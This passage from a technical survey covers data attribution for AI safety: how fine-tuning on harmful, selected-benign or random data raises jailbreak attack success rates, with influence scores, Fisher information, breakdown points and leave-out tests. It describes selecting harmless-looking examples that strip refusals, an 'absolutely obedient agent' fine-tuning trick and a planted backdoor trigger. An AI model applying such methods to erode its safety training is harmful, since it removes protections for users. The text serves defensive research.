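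For Qwen on Tulu 3, removing 187,869 examples lowered the attack success rate by 10.7 points, an average of about 0.00006 points per example. Confirming an effect that small would take around 20 billion runs with the example and as many without it, based on the sample-size formula from the leave-one-out tests and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

The average could also be misleading. In the career-advice experiment, removing 1,180 examples lowered misalignment by about 5 points, an average of 0.004 points each. Each example may have contributed about that much, or 50 of them may have contributed 0.1 points each and the rest nothing. Removing all 1,180 together gives the same result either way, but a model is much more fragile in the second case, because someone could get the whole effect by changing 50 examples. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to remove smaller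 and smaller groups from the top of the ranking and see how quickly the effect shrinks.

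## Particular bad examples or fine-tuning in general

Leave-one-out effects and influence scores give each training example a number, but searching for the few examples behind a loss of safety makes sense only if a few examples caused it. Fine-tuning might instead weaken refusals simply by moving the weights, almost regardless of what the data contain. There is evidence for both explanations, much of it from models fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples.

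### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless data can make a model comply with requests it previously refused. They collected 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored 5. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

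| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, five passes | 0.3 → 50.0 | 1.8 → 88.8 |
| Alpaca, one pass | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly, one pass | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |

The cause is obvious in the first row, where five gradient steps were enough to damage Llama. The other two rows have no obvious cause. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage with the same Alpaca data, so at least part of the loss depends on how the model is trained. But Qi and colleagues also suspected that some harmless examples did more damage than others, and warned that attackers might look for them.

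### A hundred selected examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, carried out that search. They filtered overtly harmful content and explicit refusals out of Alpaca and Dolly, then looked for the 100 remaining examples that most resembled 10 known harmful ones. One method compared the model's hidden states at the end of each answer. The other compared gradients, computed on the first ten tokens of the answer and scaled to the same length. The gradient score of an example $z$ was

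$$g(z)^\top g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)^\top g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of the 10 harmful answers and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on each selection with five seeds and tested on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

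| 100 examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 (8.6) | 8.2 (5.0) |
| Most similar hidden states | 71.0 (2.0) | 31.8 (6.0) |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.3 (17.4) |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8 (1.3) | 17.5 (12.0) |
| Highest score without $g_{\text{safe}}$ | 46.6 (17.2) | 4.9 (1.2) |
| Lowest score without $g_{\text{safe}}$ | 53.1 (10.5) | 47.9 (16.1) |

The selected Alpaca examples were about as damaging as a hundred overtly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%, and more damaging than one pass through all of Alpaca, which gave 34.6%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems.

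For this model, safety depended heavily on which 100 examples it trained on. But the scores are not always reliable, as the last two rows show. When the score left out the safe answers, the examples at the bottom of the ranking did at least as much damage as those at the top. He and colleagues suspect that this simpler score misses other factors that raise the ASR.

### A hundred random examples

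Guo and colleagues argue that no selection is necessary. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples: the standard model and two with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They used the same number of passes, batch size and learning rate as He and colleagues.

They compared random examples with two sets that should have been safer. One contained the examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The other contained the examples ranked lowest by the method in *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which looks for outliers in harmless data. The figures are again ASR in percent.

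| Model | Before | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest outlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

In the bottom right cell the order is reversed, and the supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones. Each figure is an average over only two seeds, so small differences mean little. For the two models with extra safety training, the ASR after training on 100 Alpaca examples is 85.7% and 59.6% in the paper's main results, instead of 83.0% and 63.4%.

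Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but that general drift is enough to cause it. The random examples are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to select anything to break this model. The "least similar" examples are much weaker evidence, because the similarity score, as described, uses only the harmful gradient. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples this way, without $g_{\text{safe}}$, the lowest-ranked ones gave an ASR of 53.1%, almost the same as the 52.7% to 54.6% here. When they included the safe answers, the ASR fell to 3.8%. The supposedly safe examples may therefore just be badly ranked. Guo and colleagues also state that the *most* conflicting examples break safety to a comparable degree, but they give no figures for them.

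A random hundred examples could also include a few bad ones that cause most of the damage. Ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's ASR to 50%, and if a tenth of Alpaca were similarly damaging, a random hundred would contain about ten such examples. To test this, we could split the hundred into ten groups of ten and train a separate model on each group for the same number of steps. This would take little compute, since a run lasts only 25 steps. Deleting one group at a time would be less informative, because the damage has levelled off by 100 examples. The model that reached an ASR of 85.7% with 100 examples reached 74.8% with 5,000.

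### How much depends on the training method

The random examples did so much damage only when Guo and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. With LoRA, 100 examples did far less damage. The table also gives the change in score, in percentage points, on the general-knowledge exam MMLU.

| Model | ASR, all weights | MMLU change | ASR, LoRA | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 75.4 | −14 | 2.4 | 0 |
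| Llama, 256 extra | 85.7 | −14 | 24.5 | +1 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 59.6 | −16 | 11.0 | +2 |
| Qwen, standard | 63.6 | −5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 72.4 | −3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 67.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With LoRA, the standard Llama model's attack success rate fell below its initial 6.2%. Raising it to 44.8% took 5,000 examples.

The fall in MMLU means full training did broad damage to Llama, so a comparison of safety scores should control for lost capability. But lost capability can't fully explain the rise in ASR, because Qwen2.5-7B lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU and its ASR still rose above 60%.

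The model matters too. With the same number of passes, batch size and learning rate, 100 random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 13% in one study and 76% in the other. The two studies used different models, test requests and judges, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, compare two models more cleanly by using the same test for both. They selected examples by gradient similarity and measured average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

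| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

When all the weights were trained, random examples produced about two-thirds of the rise in harmfulness for Qwen but only a quarter for Llama. With LoRA, Llama barely changed either way. So whether safety loss comes from particular examples or from fine-tuning in general seems to depend on the model and the training method.

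### Fisher information and refusals

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility of refusals with the *Fisher information matrix*. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to the $j$-th of $N$ harmful requests. They estimate the matrix, separately for each block of weights, as

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j g_j^\top.$$

A small change $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the distribution of the model's answers by a KL divergence of about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta w^\top F \Delta w$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If the model's usual answers are refusals, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures how much the refusals change when the weights move in the most sensitive direction.

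Refusals depended on few directions. The most sensitive direction, which has the largest eigenvalue, accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety training made the largest eigenvalue about a hundred times smaller in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it grew 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the largest eigenvalue for science questions grew only 1.2-fold. The researchers infer that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

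The growth in $F$ may be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. Well-learned refusals have small gradients, so safety training should make $F$ small. Once refusals become unlikely again, $F$ should grow, whatever made the model stop refusing. Measuring $F$ after each of the 25 steps would show whether it grows before or after the refusals disappear.

In another test, the researchers copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would probably restore the preference no matter which part of the network was damaged.

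Two simpler tests are more convincing. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without any training. Fine-tuning on just 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. These results suggest that the model has kept most of what it needs to refuse, and that a fairly small change determines whether it refuses or complies. Many different examples could cause such a change.

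### How curvature can steer training

Springer and colleagues tried to explain how harmless data could damage refusals even if its gradients have nothing to do with safety. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there, and $H$ the Hessian of that loss. If training follows the gradient continuously for a short time $t$, the weights move by

$$w(t) - w_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g.$$

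Suppose $g$ has no component along the few directions that matter for refusals. The first term is then harmless, but $Hg$ can still point partly in those directions. If that part has length $\gamma$, the weights move about $\gamma t^2/2$ along them. The safety loss, defined here as the drop in the average log-probability of ideal answers, grows with the square of the distance. With curvature of at least $\lambda$ in the sensitive directions, the loss is at least about

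$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the length of training therefore multiplies this loss by 16. If $g$ overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the loss grows as $t^2$ instead.

A toy model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows what this means for single examples. Both weights start at 0, refusals depend only on $y$, and the safety loss is $y^2/2$. There are two fine-tuning examples, with losses $-2x$ and $-2xy$. Gradient descent on their average loss changes only $x$ at first. Once $x$ is above 0, the second example starts to increase $y$. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $t^2/2$, and the safety loss is about $t^4/8$.

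If we delete the second example, $y$ doesn't change. If we delete the first, neither $x$ nor $y$ changes, because the gradient of $-2xy$ is zero at the start. Each example's leave-one-out effect is therefore the entire safety loss, and the two effects add up to twice the damage. The damage comes from the combination, so there is no correct way to divide it between the two examples. With interchangeable examples, the effects add up to less than the damage.

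The theorem's main form assumes that the starting model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers, though Springer and colleagues state that weaker conditions suffice. The theorem covers only the early part of training, with steps small enough to treat as continuous. The loss of safety they call inevitable is guaranteed only if $\gamma$ is large enough, and they found that calculating $Hg$ for real models takes too much compute.

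Their experiments confirmed that refusals depend on few directions, but didn't test the fourth-power law. They then used $F$ to measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights along those directions. When they trained all the weights, this *overlap score* was higher for bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary data. It did not clearly separate the 100 selected Alpaca examples from ordinary data, and with LoRA it didn't track harmfulness. Computing the score requires the change in the weights, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first.

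### Scores from the starting model

Many per-example scores use gradients from the model before fine-tuning. In the toy model, any such first-order score would be zero for both examples, because the derivative of $y^2/2$ is zero at $y = 0$. More generally, if the starting model is optimal for safety, as the theorem assumes, the gradient of the safety measure is zero, so every example scores zero, including harmful ones.

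Scores used in practice avoid this extreme by using a behavioural proxy that isn't at its optimum, such as the log-probability of written harmful answers. They may still misestimate the size of the effect. If safety training makes the largest eigenvalue of $F$ a hundred times smaller, the gradients of refusals along that direction become about ten times shorter, and the effects that a first-order score predicts shrink by the same factor. The ranking can stay the same if all the scores shrink equally, which may be one reason filters like the one behind SafeTulu can work without measuring fragility.

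Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, define an example's score as its leave-one-out effect on safety, averaged over training noise. Let $S$ be a differentiable safety measure, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $u_i(w)$ the gradient of example $i$ after any processing by the optimiser. They prove that

$$\Delta_i = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla S(w)^\top u_i(w)\big] + O(T\eta^2),$$

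where the average runs over the weights that the model passes through during fine-tuning. The last term contains the later steps' responses to the example, including the kind of steering in the toy model, and its bound grows with the length of training.

In practice, they compute a simpler score that uses a single harmful request and the starting model instead of an average over training. For $S$, they use the model's preference for beginning its answer with "I", as in "I cannot", rather than "Sure".

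Filtering works well when the bad examples form a distinct group. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that teach the model to see itself as an absolutely obedient agent, a trick from Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 75%, averaged over five seeds. Filtering the data with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, lowered it to 53%, and GradShield lowered it to 1%. With 100 overtly harmful examples, GradShield lowered the ASR from 98% to 1%. It did worse when harmful examples made up 90% of the data, leaving an ASR of 25% after two rounds of filtering. None of these tests covers the disputed case, in which all the data are harmless and the model stops refusing anyway.

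### Scores from later in training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights throughout fine-tuning on harmless data. They defined a *danger direction* as the change in the weights when a model trains on 3,000 unsafe examples, and a *safety direction* as the change when it trains on safety preferences. They then fine-tuned three models on each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

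Safety fell most after this movement had slowed. When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights at first moved quickly along the danger direction, from 0 to 6 units, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, when the weights were moving more slowly. A measure based on the beginning of training would miss most of this fall.

To score an example, Wang and colleagues compute the weight change from one training step on it. They scale this change to length 1 in each weight matrix, measure how far it points along the danger direction, and subtract how far it points along the safety direction. For the danger part, they compute the weight change at a late checkpoint of a trial fine-tuning run, where safety is most sensitive to further movement. In one case, this checkpoint was step 5,850 of about 6,250.

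They tested the score by training separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The table gives the ASR in percent for Qwen3-8B on Dolly.

| Score | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-checkpoint score | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
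| Outlier score | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |

How well a score ranks the groups depends on where in training its gradients come from. The gradient similarity score is He and colleagues' score, including the safe answers, and the group it ranked highest here was the safest of the five. Across models and datasets, it ordered the groups correctly in only one of six settings, while the late-checkpoint score did so in 10 of 12, counting two versions of the danger direction. When Wang and colleagues computed their score from a less sensitive point, the ASR for the top group fell from 71.3% to 38.4% and the order was no longer correct.

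This only partly answers the objection about curvature. The score is still a first-order estimate from one step and doesn't follow an example's effect through the rest of training. MAGIC does follow that effect, and would give both examples in the toy model a nonzero score, but each score would predict twice the true effect of deleting that example.

The choice of checkpoint is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues usually used the most sensitive checkpoint, but in some settings they switched to the third or fourth most sensitive because scores from the first predicted the damage poorly. A developer who applied the method to a new model without running the same tests would therefore probably get worse results than those published. The method is also only modestly better than simpler ones. The average gap between the top and bottom groups was 49.9 points for the late-checkpoint score and 43.8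 for a reward model that simply rates each example's safety.

The score alone also can't predict the size of the damage, which depends on the training settings. Fine-tuning on the riskiest group of Dolly examples at a fifth of the usual learning rate gave an ASR of only 13.9%.

The low ASR of the bottom groups suggests that, with LoRA, the damage depends mostly on the examples. In one test that trained all the weights, the groups stayed in the right order, but the learning rate was a tenth of the one Guo and colleagues used, and even the riskiest group reached an ASR of only 10.7%. A more direct test would train all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at Guo and colleagues' learning rate on the 100 examples that the late-checkpoint score rates safest. If the ASR still rose above 50%, the damage would be hard to attribute to particular examples, whereas an ASR near zero would mean that the earlier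 rankings had not identified the safe ones.

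## When removing a few examples changes the result

A safety team may care more about the smallest number of training examples whose removal would make a model unsafe than about the effect of any single example. Leave-one-out effects alone can't determine that number, because a model could keep refusing harmful requests after losing any one example but stop refusing after losing a particular ten.

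### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of 100 numbers it is 1%, because changing one number enough can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is about 50%.

A refusal rate can't move arbitrarily far, so a safety version needs a stated limit. Let $\tau$ be the lowest acceptable value of the measurement $m$, and let $R$ be the set of removed examples. The breakdown point for removal is

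$$b(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{\,|R| : m(A(S \setminus R)) < \tau\,\}.$$

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) defines nearly the same quantity for economic studies and calls it the *perturbation-inducing proportion*.

The breakdown point depends on which changes are allowed. Suppose the 100-label model, whose mean is 0.99, refuses only if the mean is at least 0.985. Someone who can only delete labels has to delete 34 of the 1s to make the model comply, so the breakdown point is 34%. If they can rewrite labels, changing one 1 to a 0 is enough, so the breakdown point is 1%.

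Finding the exact value requires trying every small set. Broderick and colleagues calculate that testing the removal of every set of four from 400 data points would take over 33 years if each analysis took one second. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 examples from 10,000 refusals, and each would require a training run.

### Adding up the largest influences

Broderick and colleagues replace the search with a sort.

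1. Fit the model on all the data and compute the influence of every example on $m$.
2. Sort the examples by the estimated effect of removing them, with the most damaging first.
3. Add up the first $k$ effects. The total is the *approximate maximum influence perturbation* (AMIP), an estimate of the most that removing $k$ examples could change $m$.
4. Refit the model without those $k$ examples to check.

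We estimate a breakdown point by increasing $k$ until the total crosses the limit. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same procedure to genetic data.

Suppose a safety-training set has 1,000 refusals, the trained model refuses harmful requests with an average probability of 92%, and the lowest acceptable average is 90%. The table shows how many percentage points this average falls for each of the ten most damaging removals.

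| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Running total | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1.20 | −1.45 | −1.65 | −1.85 | −2.03 | −2.18 | −2.30 | −2.40 |

The total passes −2 at the seventh example, so the estimated breakdown point is 0.7%. If retraining without those seven gives 90.3%, which is still acceptable, and retraining without the first eight gives 89.8%, the breakdown point is at most 0.8%. It could be lower, because removing some other set of five or six examples might have as large an effect.

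Real results can depend on far smaller shares of the data. In a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks and not statistically significant. When Broderick and colleagues refit the model without one influential household, the estimate changed sign to +0.40. When they refit it without 15 households, the estimate was +7.03 and statistically significant.

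A larger sample doesn't fix this kind of sensitivity. Broderick and colleagues write the AMIP as the product of a noise term $\sigma$ and a factor that depends mostly on the share removed. For the worst 1%, this factor is about 0.027 if the influences are normally distributed. The standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so with a million data points the usual 95% margin of error is about $0.002\sigma$. Removing the worst 1% could move the result about 14 times as far. If safety training behaves similarly, ten times as many refusals of the same kinds would leave the breakdown point at about the same share of the data, though an attacker would have to remove ten times as many examples.

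### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the AMIP to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each language model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

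$$\Pr[i \text{ beats } j] = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed votes most probable.

To test the leader's position, the researchers computed the influence of every vote on the score gap between the leader and a close rival. They dropped the votes that most helped keep the leader ahead, refitted all the scores and checked whether the order had changed. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the top model.

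| Ranking | Judge | Votes dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Humans | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Humans | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Humans | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Humans | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Humans | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

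Removing the two Chatbot Arena votes swapped the rankings of two preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to GPT-4's. One question was about packaging Python code, and the other was about C++ projects for a CV. GPT-5.1 judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. Upsets like these have a lot of influence on the rankings because the gradient of the loss on a vote is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability.

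Random deletions had much less effect. When a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) were dropped, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. A test with random deletions can therefore miss this kind of fragility almost entirely. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, but dropping 29 votes was enough to change the top group in that ranking.

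Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute the sensitivity mainly to narrow margins. After deleting every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to unseat the leader. After deleting every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63. They suggest that MT-bench held up better because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, whereas the arenas rely on prompts and votes from the public. The annotators can't fully explain the difference, because the MT-bench ranking judged by a language model was also far more robust than any of the arena rankings. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader may have had a larger margin.

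### From rankings to reward models

The Bradley-Terry model is also the usual basis for training reward models in RLHF. In place of one score per competitor, a network $r$ scores each response, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that a person preferred to $y^-$. It is tempting to conclude that a few careless comparisons could also change what a reward model teaches. They might, but the evidence from rankings doesn't carry over directly.

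The ranking problem is convex and has only one parameter per language model. The best fit is unique once the site fixes one score as a reference point, so refitting involves no training noise. The Hessian is small enough to invert exactly, and the check took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. In all nine datasets that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested, including two from sport, dropping the identified set did change the leader.

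A deep reward model lacks these advantages. Its loss is convex in the scores but not in the network's weights, so the influence estimates need damping and may not match retraining. One comparison can also affect unrelated requests, because the model uses the same weights to score every answer. For example, a comparison between two recipes could in principle change the reward for an answer about weapons. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, every vote that the method dropped involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

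Training a policy on the reward model can magnify small errors. If the KL penalty has weight $\kappa$, raising the reward of compliance by $\delta$ relative to refusal multiplies the best policy's odds of complying by $e^{\delta/\kappa}$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, even if the reward model still ranks the refusal first. Real training may stop well short of the best policy, so predicting the change also requires differentiating through the reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates its own training data.

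### When influences don't add up

The AMIP assumes that the effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. This fails for redundant examples, such as twenty refusals about the same laboratory procedure. Their separate effects add up to almost nothing, but removing all twenty could end the refusals. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this *amplification*. The sum can also be too large. The two fine-tuning examples damaged refusals only in combination, so removing either one prevented all the damage, and adding their separate effects counts that damage twice.

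A small regression shows how large the error can be. We fit a line through the origin to ten points at $(1, -1)$ and two at $(10, 10)$. The slope is 0.905. Removing one of the distant points lowers it only to 0.818, because the other still keeps the slope close to 1. Removing both lowers it to −1. Adding the two leave-one-out effects gives an estimated fall of 0.17, but the true fall is 1.905. Statisticians call this *masking*, since each distant point hides the importance of the other.

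The exact formula shows where the sum goes wrong. If $r_i$ is the vertical distance from the line to point $i$, then removing a set $R$ lowers the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin R} x_i^2}.$$

For the two distant points, the numerator is 19.05 and the denominator, the curvature left after the removal, is 10. The influence function instead divides by the curvature of the full dataset, 210, so it predicts a fall of 0.09.

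In this example, the influence scores rank the right two points first, so a refit would expose the problem. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, constructed cases where even a refit doesn't expose it. One has 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant cluster of 10. The slope is 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. The 10 points that the AMIP identified as worst came partly from the cluster and partly from the rest, and the slope stayed positive after refitting without them. In another case, a single extreme outlier pulled the line so close to itself that its residual, and hence its influence score, was almost zero. A refusal that a language model has learned thoroughly can get a tiny score for a similar reason.

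A *greedy* search removes the worst point, refits the model and recomputes the scores before choosing the next point. This found the damaging cluster, but for a language model it would require retraining after every removal. A greedy search can also fail at its first step. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three.

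For effects with the ratio form above, Konrad and Kuschnig can find exactly which set of $k$ points has the largest effect when removed. They start with a guess $\eta$ for that effect, score each point by $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, take the $k$ highest scores, and replace $\eta$ with the effect of removing those points. They repeat this until the set stops changing. The second term accounts for the curvature lost when a point is removed, which the influence function ignores. No such formula exists for a neural network.

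Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, offer an approximate correction that does apply to neural networks. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(w, z_i)$, so that removing $z_i$ shifts the weights by about $u_i/n$, and let $H_m$ be the Hessian of the measurement. Their estimate of the effect of removing $R$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R} \nabla m^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in R} u_i^\top H_m u_j.$$

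The first sum is the ordinary estimate, and the second compares the examples in pairs. When $m$ is a loss that curves upwards, a pair raises the estimate if its two examples move the model in similar directions and lowers the estimate if they move the model in opposite directions.

They tested the estimate on groups of similar examples in six combinations of datasets and models, with ResNet-9 the largest model. In all six, it matched the retraining results better than the ordinary sum did, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 57.3 over seven tasks when fine-tuned on the examples with the highest ordinary influence, and 63.0 when fine-tuned on random examples. Adding the pairwise term to the selection raised the average to 66.9, probably because the highest-scoring examples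 tend to resemble one another and the term penalises this overlap.

The correction would not have helped with the regression, though. The measurement there is the slope, which is the model's only weight, so $H_m$ is zero and the estimate stays at 0.09. Heo and colleagues account for the curvature of the measurement but not for how removal changes the curvature of the training loss. An earlier correction by Basu, You and Feizi does account for that change, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable on neural networks. They tested their own correction only on test loss and ability, so it is unknown whether the pairwise term helps find the examples that refusals depend on.

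### A confirmed set and a failed search

If a developer removes 8 of 1,000 examples and the retrained model is unsafe, the breakdown point is at most 0.8%, no matter how the developer chose the eight. A developer who chose them using influence scores could therefore have found a real weakness even if the scores were very inaccurate estimates of the examples' effects.

Retraining a language model once without a set of examples may not be enough to confirm that removing them changes the result. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 16 runs with the examples and 16 without. These runs should use new seeds, because the scores used to select the examples may partly reflect randomness in the original run.

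A failed search proves much less, because showing that the breakdown point is above 0.8% would require ruling out every set of eight or fewer examples. Sometimes the AMIP method finds no set that would produce the change, however many examples it removes. Broderick and colleagues warn against concluding that the result could never change, since the approximation is unreliable for large removals. Huang, Shen and colleagues also accept that masking could hide fragile rankings from their method. The same caveat applies to their own comparison, where dropping 92 votes is enough to change the leader on MT-bench, but a smaller set might also do it.

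The same caution applies to Luo and colleagues' deletion experiment. Removing 2.5% of the data barely changed the model's safety scores. This could mean that refusals were robust to the loss or that the influence scores picked the wrong examples to remove.

Proofs of robustness exist in restricted settings. Huang, Burt and colleagues describe algorithms for linear regression that give a lower bound on the number of points that must be removed to change the result. For neural networks, differential privacy gives a guarantee for groups of examples, but it impairs useful fine-tuning, as described earlier.

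## What a usable fragility metric would have to specify

A developer who removes eight examples, retrains and gets an unsafe model has learned something definite. A second developer, who rewrites eight refusals and measures a log-probability, can't compare results with the first, even if both call their number "fragility". For the removal of $k$ examples, one natural definition is

$$\Phi_k = \max_{|R| = k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[m(A(S \setminus R, \omega)) - m(A(S, \omega))\big],$$

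where $m$ is the unsafe rate, $\omega$ stands for the random choices in training, and the maximum runs over every set $R$ of $k$ training examples. Nobody can compute that maximum for a language model, so a usable metric also has to say how the developer searched for it.

### The change to the data

A report should state whether the developer removed, added or rewrote examples, how many, and at which stage of training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much such choices matter. Their model, a logistic regression trained on pictures of clothing, had a single best fit, so they could calculate effects without the usual approximations. Removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings of the same data. The ranking also depended on how the model's response to the change was represented, and rankings from a single gradient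 step were almost uncorrelated with those from the inverse-Hessian formula.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate for one action, such as removing a document, does not justify another, such as replacing the data mixture.

The stage matters because a good result from deleting refusals in safety training is no evidence that the model will survive a customer's fine-tuning.

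### Sampled answers and a proxy

The behaviour has to be something the model does, so the main measurement should be a count of the unsafe answers it generated. The report should specify the requests, the judge, the judge's cutoff and the sampling settings. If the developer used influence scores, the report should also state which proxy the developer used and how much that proxy changed when the count changed.

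Li and colleagues found that a poorly chosen proxy can miss the responsible examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on school science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Proxies based on the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while a proxy based on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The explanation proxy did better at finding the mismatched explanations with plain gradient similarity, scoring 0.596 against 0.242 for a proxy based on the margin between answers.

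In another test, planted examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. TracIn scored 0.872 with the answer token as its proxy and 0.481 with the average loss over the whole response, the more common choice. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest using the answer token cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

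### Lost capability

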